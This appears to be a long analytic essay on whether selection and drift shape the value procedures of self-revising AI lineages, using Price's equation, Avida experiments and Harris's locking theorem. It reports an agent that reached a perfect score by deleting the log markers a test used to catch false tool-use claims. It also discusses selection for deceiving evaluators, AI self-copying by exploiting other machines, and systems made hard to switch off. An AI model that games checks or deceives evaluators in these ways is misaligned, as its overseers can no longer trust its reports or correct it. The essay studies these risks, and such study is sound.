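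Persistence explains much less than selection among drafts. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, illustrates the limit with stars. A star that explodes soon after it forms is less likely to be visible tonight, so the visible stars tend to be long-lived. But a long-lived star doesn't pass its longevity on to new stars, and nobody expects astronomers to find intricate internal structures that help stars burn longer. Similarly, persistence can explain why a lineage settled on a stable clause, but not why the clause has any complicated feature or why it appears in other lineages. Unlike a star, though, a stable clause governs how the system revises everything else while the clause remains in force, so a clause that persisted by accident can shape much of the system's later work.

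How long a system keeps revising its values is an open question. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, performance levels off quickly in most loops where a model improves itself without help, but a model may keep rewriting its values after that.

### Copying fidelity and the number of generations

Yudkowsky argues mainly against the belief that selection follows automatically wherever competitors share limited resources and can pass on their characteristics. He asks how *much* selection there would be. Evolution builds complex adaptations only when entities replicate with high fidelity, their traits and reproductive success vary substantially, and the two stay correlated. New individuals must also frequently replace a large part of the population, and all of this must continue for many generations.

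Corporations do not pass on their traits accurately enough for selection to accumulate. They compete, go bankrupt and occasionally spin off new companies, but much of a company's character comes from its executives, who cannot be copied. If each spin-off keeps half of what was distinctive about its parent, only a sixteenth is left after four generations, so earlier selection has almost no effect on the present. DNA, by contrast, copies with about one error per hundred million bases in each generation. A gene that gives a 3% advantage can therefore last through the 768 generations that Yudkowsky calculates it needs to spread, and a second gene that depends on the first can then evolve.

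His other example fails for the opposite reason. Engineers could encrypt the instructions of self-copying nanodevices so that changing one bit would scramble the whole text. Every device would then pass on an exact copy of the original instructions, leaving almost no variation for selection to act on.

AI lineages have had few generations so far. A developer that replaces its main model every four months produces thirty generations in a decade. Hendrycks replies that AI systems designing their own successors could produce several generations in minutes. Copying could also become more faithful, even for companies. Rainey suggests that if a business put its routines, training protocols and decision structures into a portable AI system, others could copy that system into new settings, and businesses would gain the heredity they now lack.

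A variant that starts at 1% of a population and leaves 3% more successors than its rivals in each generation needs about 311 generations to reach 99%. If it leaves twice as many successors as its rivals, it needs 14. Developers can select far more strongly than that, since they often build on one candidate and discard all the others.

Models write the value procedures, so selection only has to choose among them. Yudkowsky describes something similar in corporations, where people supply the complex designs and bankruptcy adds only a few bits of selection. A few bits are enough to decide between two amendment clauses. A commenter on his essay gave the example of nanodevices that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If one device had a faulty circuit, its descendants could overrun the rest after a single step of selection, without any new machinery. The objection therefore works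 against the idea that a few dozen generations of blind selection will produce subtle defences for a value procedure, but it has little force against the idea that selection will sort procedures that models have already written.

### If AI systems could copy their values exactly

A different objection is that AI systems will compete, but competition will not keep selecting among their values. Software can copy itself perfectly, which no animal can do. If AI systems also learn to build more capable successors with exactly the same values, the mix of values at that point could become permanent. Systems with unusual values need not lose out, because a patient system can adopt whatever strategy wins, gather resources, and use them later for what it cares about.

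Perpetuating values across generations requires each successor to keep exactly the same values while improving in everything else, which is much harder than copying a file. Current models have no separate component for values that an engineer could move to a new architecture. Training a new model on the same value document preserves the words, but the new model may apply them differently.

Checking successors for such differences also takes resources. Imagine two lineages that would both double their resources in each generation, except that one spends 5% of the result on verifying its successors. After fifty generations, the lineage that verifies has about 8% of the other's resources, but the other's values have probably changed. Competition has then favoured a low concern for preserving values rather than any particular value. The example overstates the advantage of skipping verification,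 because an unchecked successor might break down or turn against the system that made it, and some intermediate level of caution may do best. Even so, competition would affect how faithfully values pass on.

Even perfect copying would not end selection at once. If a hundred lineages have different values and copy them exactly, no new variants arise, but lineages whose values help them gain resources can still displace the others. The objection therefore depends on both of its claims, that copying is exact and that values make no difference to competitive success.

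### Usefulness and drift

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen argues that AI systems have no inherent values because, unlike organisms, they don't have to keep replacing their own parts and finding energy. A thirsty animal travels a long way to find water, but if the electricity fails in a data centre, the AI system stops and human staff restore the supply. Heylighen expects selection by users to produce submissive systems that flatter people and sometimes confirm their delusions, not systems that want to dominate.

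Selection for usefulness is still selection, and what it favors depends on who the user is. When a model evaluates drafts of its successor's value procedure, the model is the user, so selection favors the draft the model rates highest. Human preferences affect the result only as far as the model applies them.

Drift could matter more than either survival or usefulness. The economist Hanson argues in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* that this may already be true of human norms. People cannot easily depart from the norms of those around them, so norms improve mainly when whole cultures succeed or fail. Cultures now differ less from one another, face less pressure, and change faster from within than they did a few centuries ago. Hanson thinks it plausible, though not obvious, that on balance they are moving away from norms that help societies last, and he cites falling fertility as a consequence.

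A handful of AI developers with similar value documents could be in the same position. Chance has a large effect even in big populations. A new mutation with a 3% advantage has only about a 6% probability of spreading to the whole population, by the rule Yudkowsky uses.

For digital minds in general, though, Hanson expects much stronger selection. If owners can increase the number of these minds faster than the economy grows, and regulation allows it, he expects wages to fall to subsistence level, and poverty and war to eliminate some cultures again. He sees no reason for their internal drift to differ much from ours, after allowing for their faster pace of change. Drift would still outweigh selection mainly if humans controlled these minds so tightly that they could not form their own cultures. His argument therefore counts against selection among AI systems under close human control, but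 hardly against selection among independent ones.

### Breeding and blind selection

Hendrycks goes well beyond Lewontin's conditions, arguing that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. By this he means behaviour that spreads a system's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. For example, a company is more likely to keep using an AI system if switching it off would disrupt daily operations than if it is easy to switch off. Similarly, an agent under the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has all the options of an agent under the rule "don't break the law", plus others. Competition then pushes companies to delegate more decisions and to drop checks that have caught nothing for months.

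His historical evidence is the move from programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules engineers could read, to deep learning systems, whose workings they mostly cannot. Developers gave up transparency for better performance. This shows that competition can lead developers to give up some safety properties, but it is not evidence that selfish systems have had an advantage. The off-switch example applies directly to value procedures. If a dozen tests and documents all refer to an amendment clause, a company will hesitate to replace it, even if it is a poor one.

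Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but reject the conclusions Hendrycks draws from this. In their view, Hendrycks starts from a definition that includes breeding, but the conclusions hold only for *blind* selection, in which no intelligent agent decides what reproduces. Humans control the reproduction of domesticated animals. They have bred many dogs to be gentle and obedient by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from reproducing, and they have bred others to fight. AI systems are domesticated in this sense, since GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich stress that domesticated systems are not necessarily safe, because their safety depends on what the breeders want.

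They argue that competition between companies need not spoil this, and point to aviation, which became safer in a competitive market because passengers and regulators demanded safety. The security failures behind the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. They concede that AI has a wider range of uses than an aircraft and is harder to understand, but people also bred animals for centuries without knowing how inheritance worked.

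They extend the argument to systems that improve themselves. They argue that such a system would plan its own development by explicit criteria, so selection would be no more blind than under human control. This is the weakest part of their case when applied to value procedures. A dog breeder's preference for gentle dogs does not come from the dogs, but a self-revising system chooses its next value procedure by criteria that belong to the one it inherited, and it can rewrite those criteria. Each choice may be carefully considered without anyone having chosen where the series leads. Charles Darwin described a case between planned breeding and natural selection, which he called unconscious selection, where people who favour certain animals gradually change the breed without planning to. A developer who keeps the models with the best scores may be changing their value procedures in the same way.

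Boudry and Friederich also consider a system that hides its selfish aims to get through selection. They object that this scenario presupposes the selfishness it is meant to explain. That objection is fair when the claim is about selfish motives, but a faulty value procedure can pass a test even if the system is hiding nothing.

*Evolvable AI* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research says AI systems could also pass on acquired traits and improve by design, without waiting for useful random mutations. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry welcomes the distinction, which resembles his own, but thinks the paper exaggerates how close the dangerous scenario is.

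In their *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that breeding can also go wrong, because breeders of complex AI systems can test only behaviour, and such tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting weaknesses in other machines. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve, but think it could make an ecosystem scenario possible. They base their view of the timing on what they call converging "intuition" among experts and on the principle that uncertainty does not justify delay when the harm could be irreversible. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) object that regulators cannot use the distinction until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

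The limits of testing behaviour matter most for value procedures. Anyone who selects between two procedures by testing them can't tell them apart if they give the same answers to every test question, even if only one would allow outsiders to correct it ten generations later.

### Where the conditions hold

| Setting | Variation | Inheritance | Persistence because of the procedure's own features |
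|---|---|---|---|
| Competing developers | Between companies | Loose, with much borrowing | Uncertain, since chips and capability may decide |
| One developer choosing among candidates | Present, but narrower | Close | Yes, where the tests respond to the procedure |
| One system without rivals | Among drafts, and over time | Close from one revision to the next | Yes, through approval by the current procedure or difficulty of amendment |

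Only the first two settings contain a lasting population of the kind Lewontin described. Human breeders now control both, but the domestication argument weakens in any setting once models supply the criteria for choosing their successors.

Exact copying would prevent new variation only in procedures that forbid revision. A model can pass an open-ended procedure to its successor unchanged, and the successor can then amend it. Here, accurate copying makes cumulative selection easier. Yudkowsky's conditions include faithful inheritance over many generations and substantial variation, and a lineage that copies its procedure perfectly between occasional revisions has both, much as DNA combines accurate copying with rare mutations. The encrypted nanodevices avoid evolution because their instructions can never change. A developer could protect a value procedure in the same way only by giving up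 the ability to correct it.

Every model in a lineage might inherit the same instruction to find out what is valuable, word for word, but revise the method for finding out. After enough revisions, the first and last models could share that instruction and still disagree about almost everything it requires.

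## The mathematics of selection among self-revising procedures

A lineage that keeps revising its procedure for finding out what is valuable may get better or worse at it for two reasons. Some procedures leave more successors than others, and revision changes each procedure between generations. In 1970 George Price published an equation that separates these two effects for any measurable trait in any population.

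### The Price equation

Suppose each procedure has a score z for how well it tracks value, such as the fraction of hard cases that it judges correctly. Nobody can measure such a score for values today, but the equation requires only that there be one. Let w be the procedure's fitness, and let Δz be the average score of its successors minus its own. A bar marks the population average (z̄, w̄), and E also stands for an average over the population. From one generation to the next,

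change in z̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

A procedure with w successors counts w times in the next generation, so the new average score is E(w(z + Δz))/w̄. Subtracting the old average, z̄, leaves the sum of two terms, E(wΔz)/w̄ and (E(wz) − w̄z̄)/w̄. The numerator of the second term is the covariance of w and z.

The covariance term measures selection. It is positive if procedures that track value well tend to leave more successors, and negative if they tend to leave fewer. The remaining term, which biologists call transmission, measures revision. It is the average change in score, with each procedure weighted by its number of successors.

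Suppose a company's teams use three equally common procedures for amending their value documents, and deadlines make the quicker ones spread faster.

| Procedure | Tracking (z) | Fitness (w) | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A month's trial | 0.9 | 0.8 | 33% | 27% |
| A week's review | 0.6 | 1.0 | 33% | 33% |
| An afternoon's comparison | 0.3 | 1.2 | 33% | 40% |

Average tracking starts at 0.60 and average fitness is 1. The average of wz is (0.72 + 0.60 + 0.36)/3 = 0.56, so the covariance is 0.56 − 0.60 = −0.04, and selection lowers average tracking to 0.56. If revision also adds 0.05 to every procedure's tracking, the next generation averages 0.61. Average tracking can therefore rise even while the worst procedure spreads, provided that revision adds more than selection removes.

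A uniform gain of 0.05 is a generous assumption, because each procedure judges its own amendments and a bad procedure may judge them badly. Suppose revision adds 0.05 to the month's trial, leaves the week's review unchanged and takes 0.05 from the afternoon's comparison. These changes average zero, but the afternoon's comparison has more successors than the month's trial, so the revision term is (0.8 × 0.05 − 1.2 × 0.05)/3, or about −0.007, and average tracking falls to 0.553. Whether revision can keep average tracking from falling therefore depends mostly on how well the fittest procedures revise themselves.

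Selection can also run out of variants. If these three procedures are the only ones, the afternoon's comparison eventually displaces the other two, and the covariance falls to zero because no variation remains. Without revision, selection could therefore cause a total loss of at most 0.30, from 0.60 to 0.30. A self-revising lineage, however, keeps producing new variants for selection to act on.

Replacing z with fitness gives a result that Ronald Fisher published in 1930. The covariance of w with itself is its variance, which is never negative, so without revision average fitness cannot fall. In the example, average fitness rises from 1.00 to about 1.03 in the same generation that selection lowers average tracking to 0.56.

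Price's equation holds for any population by arithmetic, so it predicts nothing without values for the covariance and the effect of revision. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, considers it useful mainly as a general theory of selection. A covariance between tracking and fitness also doesn't show that tracking affects fitness. It can come from luck in a small population, and in the example it comes from speed. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe a similar effect in language models. Training makes highly rewarded outputs more probable, and any trait common in those outputs spreads with them, even if the reward doesn't depend on it. Their version of Price's equation closely matched the changes they measured in small models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a related equation that predicted how behaviours would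 develop during training.

In human culture, the revision term may matter more than selection. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) suggests that traditions may look well designed more because of biases in how people pass them on than because of selection among them. The same could easily be true of value procedures, since a model can rewrite half a document in one generation.

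### A locked procedure against an open one

A procedure that rewrites itself stops being the procedure it was, so revision affects its survival as well as its quality. Suppose an open procedure has a fitness of 1.1 but revises itself in 20% of its successors, while a locked procedure, which never changes, has a fitness of 1.0. On average, the open procedure leaves 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 copies of itself per generation and the locked one leaves 1. The ratio of locked to open copies therefore grows by a factor of 1/0.88, or about 1.136, in each generation. If the locked procedure starts with 1% of the copies, the ratio must rise from 1/99 to 1 for the two to be equally common, which takes ln 99/ln 1.136, or about 36 generations.

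In general, a locked procedure with fitness w_L outgrows an open one with fitness w_O and revision rate u if

w_L > w_O(1 − u)

With the fitnesses above, the open procedure maintains its share of the population only if it revises itself in fewer than one successor in eleven. This condition does not depend on whether the revisions correct serious mistakes or introduce them.

*Quasispecies Made Simple* describes a similar effect in organisms, called "survival of the flattest", in which an inferior type displaces a superior one because more of its mutations leave it essentially unchanged. A vaguely worded value procedure might benefit in the same way if most rewordings did not change how models applied it.

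The calculation leaves out the revised procedures, and including them can reverse the result. Suppose they are also open and have the same fitness of 1.1. Open procedures as a class then lose nothing through revision, and they grow 10% faster than the locked one. Over the same 36 generations, the locked procedure falls from 1% of the whole population to about 0.03%, even though it gains on the original open procedure throughout.

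Suppose the revised procedures are much less fit than the locked one. The locked one then takes over completely, and how unfit the revised ones are barely matters. *Phenotypic Mutation Rates and the Abundance of Abnormal Proteins in Yeast* sets out the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane's principle that the average fitness of a large population settles at a level that depends on its best type and how often that type mutates. If the inferior types never mutate back, their fitness doesn't affect that level.

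The outcome therefore depends on how revision usually affects fitness. Altenberg, Liberman and Feldman proved, for a broad class of genetic models, that selection favours producing less new variation when a population is near equilibrium under constant conditions. At that point the best available types are already common, and most changes reduce fitness. *Implications of the Reduction Principle for Cosmological Natural Selection* (2013) summarises the theorem by Samuel Karlin that underlies this result: if things grow at rates that depend on their state, more movement between states slows overall growth. Altenberg (2012) notes that the principle extends to traditionalism in human culture.

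Changing conditions can have the opposite effect. *Evolution in changing environments* starts from the established finding that variable environments favour mechanisms that increase diversity. AI development is far from equilibrium, which helps systems that keep revising how they write code or search for information. It is less clear that the same pressure applies to their value procedures, since that depends on whether evaluators' demands on those procedures also change.

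### An experiment with self-copying programs

Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, ran a contest much like the one between the locked and open procedures. They used Avida, a virtual world in which small programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. A program reproduces faster if it can perform certain logical operations, which the ancestral program could not perform.

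Populations of programs first evolved for about 15,000 generations at one of fifteen fixed mutation rates. Fitness was highest at about 4.6 mutations per copy. Programs with this rate then competed against programs that were identical except that they never mutated. In all 50 runs, the non-mutating programs drove the others extinct in fewer than 40 generations, but they could not adapt any further. When the mutation rate could also evolve, it ended far below the best rate, even in populations that started above that rate and passed through it on the way down.

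Clune and colleagues traced this to *fitness valleys*, places where a program has to get worse before it can get better. In a simplified world with no valleys or narrow ones, near-optimal mutation rates evolved. Wide valleys lowered the rates, although individual contests could still favor higher ones. With a moderately wide valley, programs with the best long-term rate won 238 of 250 contests against non-mutating programs and lost 2. But each change in the environment started another wait for a useful mutation and gave low-mutation types another chance to invade. Lower rates then made the next useful mutation take even longer to appear.

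Improving a value procedure may often require changes that make results worse at first. If the company brings back the month's trial with human reviewers, its next release will be late, and years may pass before the reviewers catch an error that would have mattered. The Avida experiment suggests that selection on immediate results would then favour keeping the quicker clause. However, Avida's mutations are random, whereas a model that revises a procedure can foresee some of the consequences and might plan a series of changes that gets past the initial loss.

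### Harris's tree of designs

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, replaces random mutation with a tree of programs. Each program's branches lead to the successors it might design, each with its own probability. A successor may have little in common with the program that designed it, and no lineage returns to an earlier design.

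In this model, people cannot control which successors a program proposes, but they decide how much computing power its descendants receive. That allocation is the program's fitness, so the model's results about maximising fitness are about maximising allocated computing power. Harris introduces the programs' usefulness to people only at the end, as a separate quantity.

Fisher's result no longer applies because revision is now large and constant, so fitness need not rise. The simplest counterexample is a tree with a single path, where each program has only one possible successor. If every program receives less computing power than the one before, average fitness falls forever. Selection can't stop the decline because it needs alternatives to act on, and only the current programs can supply them.

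A program's own fitness is also a poor predictor of its long-run success, since its descendants may do much better or worse. Harris measures that success by the *lineage exponent*, the long-run geometric mean of the average fitness among the program's descendants. Suppose one lineage triples in its first generation and then stays the same size, while another grows by half in every generation. The first lineage is larger for two generations but falls behind in the third. Its exponent is 1, while the second lineage's is 1.5. Over time, the lineage with the larger exponent comes to make up almost the whole population.

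A descendant's exponent can be lower than its ancestor's but never higher, because the ancestor's lineage already includes everything the descendant will produce. Some exponents may not exist, since a lineage can alternate between good and bad periods of ever-increasing length. If they all exist, a branch survives in the long run only if it keeps the exponent of the program at the root.

Selection can still favor a value procedure that leaves its lineage with less computing power now, if it leads to successors that acquire more later. Finding out what is valuable gives the procedure no selective advantage unless it also brings in resources.

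### Locked copies

Harris then identifies a condition that would make fitness rise reliably, called *η-locking*, where η (eta) is a fixed probability above zero. Every program must have at least this probability of producing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original, and all its descendants are locked copies too. If there is also an upper limit f* to the fitness that any program in the tree can reach, average fitness converges to f* (Theorem 6.6) and the locked copies' share of the population converges to 100% (Corollary 6.8).

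The proof compares growth rates. Once a program with fitness close to f* appears, its locked copies multiply at that rate permanently. Less fit unlocked programs grow more slowly. Equally fit ones lose a fraction η of their successors to locking in every generation, and locked programs never unlock.

This leak alone is enough for a takeover. Suppose η is 5% and every program, locked or not, already has the maximum fitness. The unlocked share then shrinks by 5% per generation, to about 8% after 50 generations and 1% after 90. At three generations a year, reaching 1% would take thirty years, though the theorem itself sets no time limit.

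Harris presents locking mainly as something useful, although this result may look like a proof that locked value procedures will prevail. If people can estimate a system's real usefulness accurately and allocate computing power accordingly, locked copies prevent later generations from losing what earlier ones achieved. A weaker safeguard requires only that every program have some chance of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, and it does not stop average fitness from rising and falling forever.

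The danger arises when fitness and usefulness diverge. Harris shows that, under mild conditions, the population's expected usefulness converges to the average usefulness of programs with maximum fitness. If the programs that gain the most computing power are of mediocre use to people, the population's usefulness becomes mediocre and stays that way. The conditions exclude catastrophes of unlimited size. If a single badly behaved program can cause one, even a tiny share of such programs can ruin the expected outcome.

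The results apply only partly to value procedures. A locked program in Harris's sense copies the whole system unchanged, so its coding ability stays fixed along with its values. Developers who want better models have good reason to stop funding it. The theorem does not cover the more worrying case, in which the value procedure stays fixed while the rest of the system keeps improving.

The upper limit on fitness matters for the same reason. Without one, each generation could contain a new unlocked program so much fitter than its predecessors that its offspring outnumber all the locked copies made before. Harris constructs an example in which the locked share stays at about η and nearly all the other programs at any time have zero fitness. Locked copies take over if progress in earning resources levels off, but not necessarily if it continues without limit.

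The locking condition requires a locked copy to have the same fitness as the original. Developers could also break this condition deliberately by refusing computing power to any system that cannot be amended, which would reduce its fitness to zero. The takeover therefore depends on how people allocate resources, which they can change. To keep the mathematics manageable, Harris also leaves out communication between AI systems, strategic behaviour, and the reuse of code from other lineages, although developers routinely borrow from one another.

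### Deception and objective scores

Harris's Proposition 7.2 applies the theorem to a population in which deceiving evaluators increases fitness. A program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deception. Under η-locking and bounded fitness, both parts converge to their maximum, even if deception can add only a little to fitness. For example, if capability can contribute at most 10 and deception at most 1, total fitness cannot exceed 11. Once the average total reaches 10.9, deception must be contributing at least 0.9 on average, because capability can account for no more than 10.

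This result depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that the contributions add together, and the second is that they evolve independently, so that a deceptive program is as likely as any other to design a capable successor. If deceiving people used up effort that would otherwise go into design, a program might not be able to reach both maxima, and the result would depend on the trade-off.

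The proposition holds even without an intention to deceive, since the same mathematics applies to anything that attracts computing power without making a system more useful, such as fluent justifications for a procedure's amendments.

Harris provisionally advises basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, rather than on human judgement. This should weaken selection for deceiving human evaluators. Harris acknowledges that it leaves *reward hacking*, in which a system scores well without doing what the score was meant to measure. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) recounts an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, an AI agent that modifies its own code. One of its descendants, which was supposed to stop falsely claiming to have used tools, achieved a perfect score by removing the log markers that the test used to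 detect such claims.

The advice has a more basic problem when applied to value procedures, because there is no objective score for how well they track value. A developer could score procedures on a fixed set of moral questions with agreed answers. The advantage is that people wrote the answers before the candidates existed, so no candidate could flatter them. But this method rewards agreement with those people even where they are wrong.

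The alternative is a score that has nothing to do with values, such as how much code a system completes in a week. Nobody has to judge moral questions, and the score may be perfectly accurate. But it still selects among value procedures through their side effects, such as the way a month's trial slows down coding. In the earlier example, the fitnesses of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 came from speed, which is easy to measure objectively. An objective score removes the reward for fooling a judge, but the covariance between fitness and tracking can remain as negative as before.

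Objective tests are more promising for the factual claims a procedure relies on. The judges in Trier could in principle have checked how often torture made demonstrably innocent people confess. A procedure that fails such a test is defective whatever the truth about value, but one that passes can still weigh the facts badly.

### Searching towards the wrong target

Lo and Zhao, of MIT, examine what happens when a self-improving system has the wrong target. In their model, each generation lives through one of two conditions, such as a wet or a dry year. Each individual takes an action suited to one condition and has offspring only if that condition occurs. A lineage's behaviour is the fraction f of its members that take the wet-year action. If wet years occur with probability p, the lineage grows fastest in the long run when f equals p. A lineage whose members all took the wet-year action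 would die out in the first dry year.

Any other behaviour costs the lineage some growth. The expected loss per generation, on a logarithmic scale, is

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

which is zero at f = p and increases roughly with the square of the distance from it. Lo and Zhao then let the probability of a wet year change permanently from 0.4 to 0.6. Nearly everyone still behaves as before, but one individual in 10,000 already has the new best behaviour.

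In the simulations, natural selection alone took about 145 generations to reduce the population's loss to 1% of its initial level, because the rare well-adapted lineage first had to become common. When individuals could also learn, closing a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation and passing on the improvement, it took about 22 generations. In the fastest version, the system also generated variants of its own behaviour, and an evaluator kept the one nearest the target. This version took about 6.2 generations with one variant at a time and 3.9 with ten.

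Theorem 5 covers the case where the evaluator has the wrong target. Search and learning move the system towards that target at the same long-run rate as they would towards the right one, and more variants get it there sooner. The system improves steadily by the evaluator's measure, but its true loss settles above zero. The population eventually recovers because natural selection still works through actual offspring, so the lineage that had the right behaviour from the start outgrows the misdirected one.

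In this model, this recovery is slower when the evaluator's error is smaller, and a slight error can last almost indefinitely. Suppose the evaluator's target is 0.55 instead of 0.60. With the settings that Lo and Zhao use, the system closes nearly all the distance to 0.55 in about ten generations. The formula then gives the correct lineage a growth advantage of only about 0.005 per generation. Starting from one individual in 10,000, that lineage would need roughly 1,800 generations to make up half the population. With a target of 0.30, it would need only about 50.

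The correction depends on two conditions that may not hold for value procedures. First, a surviving lineage must already have the right behaviour and keep it. A developer who builds on a single candidate and discards the rest may have discarded the correct one, and then selection cannot restore it. Second, the right behaviour must be the one that makes a lineage grow fastest. Lo and Zhao define it that way, so selection on real outcomes necessarily favours it. The argument about value procedures starts from the possibility that the right procedure is not the fastest-growing one. If it isn't, selection on real outcomes has no general tendency to correct mistakes about value and can make them worse.

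### Whether values get feedback from outside

If an engineer miscalculates a load, the bridge may fall down, however the engineer checks calculations. Mistakes about value rarely have such an immediate effect. Slaveholding societies lasted for centuries, and their prosperity was no evidence that slavery was right.

People who suffer from a bad judgement can object to it, which provides some feedback, and resistance eventually helped to restrain the witch trials. But this feedback depends on who is hurt. Enslaved people always objected, but for most of that time their objections had little influence over who received land, credit or political support. Animals and future generations cannot object at all. If a value procedure served people badly, an AI developer would hear quickly from those who were paying customers, but might never hear from anyone else.

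How strong this feedback is as evidence also depends on what value is. If value is what people would endorse after ideal reflection, the reactions of people who have lived with a judgement and learned more about its effects are relevant evidence, though weaker if the AI system has spent years advising them. If moral truths are independent of everyone's attitudes, the reactions are evidence only to the extent that people can perceive those truths, and Street's dilemma applies to the reactions too.

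Feedback affects selection only if it changes how many successors a procedure leaves. Even if a review panel identified the best of the company's three procedures every time, the selection term would remain at −0.04 if its reports didn't influence which one the teams adopted. If the company did act on the reports, and they measured tracking exactly, it could bring the selection term to zero by raising the fitness of the month's trial from 0.8 to 1.0 and lowering that of the afternoon's comparison from 1.2 to 1.0. If the panel's scores showed only half of the real differences, the company would have to respond twice as strongly to each point of difference, and if they showed none, no response based on them would help.

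## Memes and ideas that spread without being true or good

Beliefs and customs also pass between people with little feedback on whether they are right, and since the 1970s biologists and philosophers have argued about how far selection explains which of them last. The argument began with *The Selfish Gene* (1976), in which the biologist Richard Dawkins described genes as *replicators*, things that multiply while keeping their structure nearly intact. He proposed that human culture also contains replicators, which he called *memes*, from a Greek word for what people imitate. The psychologist Susan Blackmore retraces his reasoning in *Memetics does provide a useful way*. People copy things from one another, change them through mistakes and recombination, and choose what to copy and from whom, so heredity, variation and selection are all present. A meme can become common without being true or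 helping anyone, because replicators become common to the extent that they copy accurately, make many copies and are stable, as the cognitive scientist Keith Stanovich explains in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004).

Many researchers on cultural evolution accept that selection can make a custom look designed when nobody designed it. According to Hofhuis and Boudry, these researchers tend to look for a benefit to the group. On this view, a food taboo or ritual spreads because the groups that observe it stick together and do well. Dawkins added that a custom might have its form simply because that form helps the custom itself spread. The claim about AI value procedures applies Dawkins's idea to methods of judging what is valuable.

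Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett later compared some belief systems to parasites. Most viruses in the human body are harmless or even useful, since a virus that kills its host soon loses its home. But rabies makes a dog aggressive, which endangers the dog and helps the virus spread through bites. In *Comment on Boudry*, Dennett (2018) gives the example of the lancet fluke, a worm that drives an ant up a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to swallow it. The fluke does this without understanding it, and Dennett argues that a meme can come to exploit people just as mindlessly.

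According to Percival's summary of Dawkins, an absurd doctrine will spread if it gets its carriers to copy it and comes with attitudes that keep contrary evidence away. A chain letter meets the first condition by threatening misfortune to anyone who doesn't send it to five others. The number of letters grows as long as more than one in five recipients obeys, whether or not the threat is true.

### Stanovich's tests

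In Point of Inquiry's *Keith Stanovich* (2007), a podcast interview about his book, Stanovich grants that the vast majority of beliefs probably spread because they are useful to the people who hold them. He uses the concept of memes only to allow for the exceptions. Psychologists traditionally ask what about a person leads them to hold a belief, and he thinks they should also ask what about a belief leads people to hold it.

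Stanovich offers four rules for deciding which memes to keep. People should avoid memes that harm them and prefer beliefs that are true. They should be wary of desires that would rule out other desires later, as when a cult makes its members cut off family and friends. They should also distrust any meme that resists evaluation, such as "I have faith, don't question." The claim that blood circulates in the veins and arteries needs no such protection from doubters because anyone can check it, and Stanovich asks why a belief that was good for its holder would need any.

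*A Taxonomy of Bias*, a summary of one of his later books, lists several ways a belief can prevent people from evaluating it. The belief can be impossible to refute, or it can include the idea that blind faith is a virtue. Testing it can also seem too dangerous. For example, some groups that practise female genital mutilation believe that a baby will die if its head touches the clitoris during birth, and few parents would risk testing this.

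The last two rules carry over to value procedures most directly. A locked procedure breaks the rule against ruling out later desires, since it settles in advance what every successor may come to value. The rule about evaluation needs more care, because a procedure can resist revision without resisting evaluation, or the reverse. Germany's constitution forbids certain amendments, but anyone may argue that the ban is a mistake. A company could allow changes to its value document at any time but let only the current model examine how the document works in practice. The company's arrangement is more suspicious, although it looks more flexible.

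The rule can also lead people to accept a bad procedure or reject a sound one. Barker's fortune-teller lets anyone evaluate crystal-gazing, provided they use the crystal ball, so an invitation to evaluate means little unless the evaluator can use independent methods. A sound procedure may also have good reason to limit evaluation. A model that reopened its commitment to honesty whenever a user produced a clever argument would soon be talked out of it by the most persistent users. Stanovich's example of the circulation of blood works because the evidence is easy to interpret and hardly anyone gains by misinterpreting it. When evaluators are biased or manipulative, true and false beliefs both need some protection, so it is more useful to ask whether a competent evaluator can still test the belief.

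### Whether anyone stands apart from their memes

For Stanovich, the person who applies his rules is the *vehicle*, the human being who carries both genes and memes and whose interests can conflict with the spread of either. Dawkins had written that humans alone can rebel against the "selfish replicators", and Stanovich proposes a way to do so in two stages. The first is ordinary rationality, which serves a person's goals even where evolved impulses would not. But people may have picked up those goals without thinking, so in the second stage they examine the goals themselves. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt between an addict who wants the drug and one who also wants not to want it. The second addict has begun to judge a desire, though they may still behave exactly like the first.

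Dennett and Blackmore both doubt that there is a self untouched by memes, but they draw different conclusions. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett held that a human mind is largely the result of memes restructuring a brain, so the independent mind defending itself against foreign memes is a myth. He still thought that persons are real and can have reasons of their own. A self made mostly of memes can therefore judge a particular meme, just as a committee can expel one of its members.

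In *Response to review of The Meme Machine*, Blackmore describes the self as a *memeplex*, a group of memes that have joined for mutual protection and support. It is a story about an inner self that doesn't exist, and its function is to serve memes, not people or their genes. She ended *The Meme Machine* with the words "there is no one to rebel." In *The Robot's Rebellion*, her review of Stanovich's book, she asks why anyone who has given up the inner self should side with the vehicle. A person could rationally put the ecosystem first, or the memes of great science and literature.

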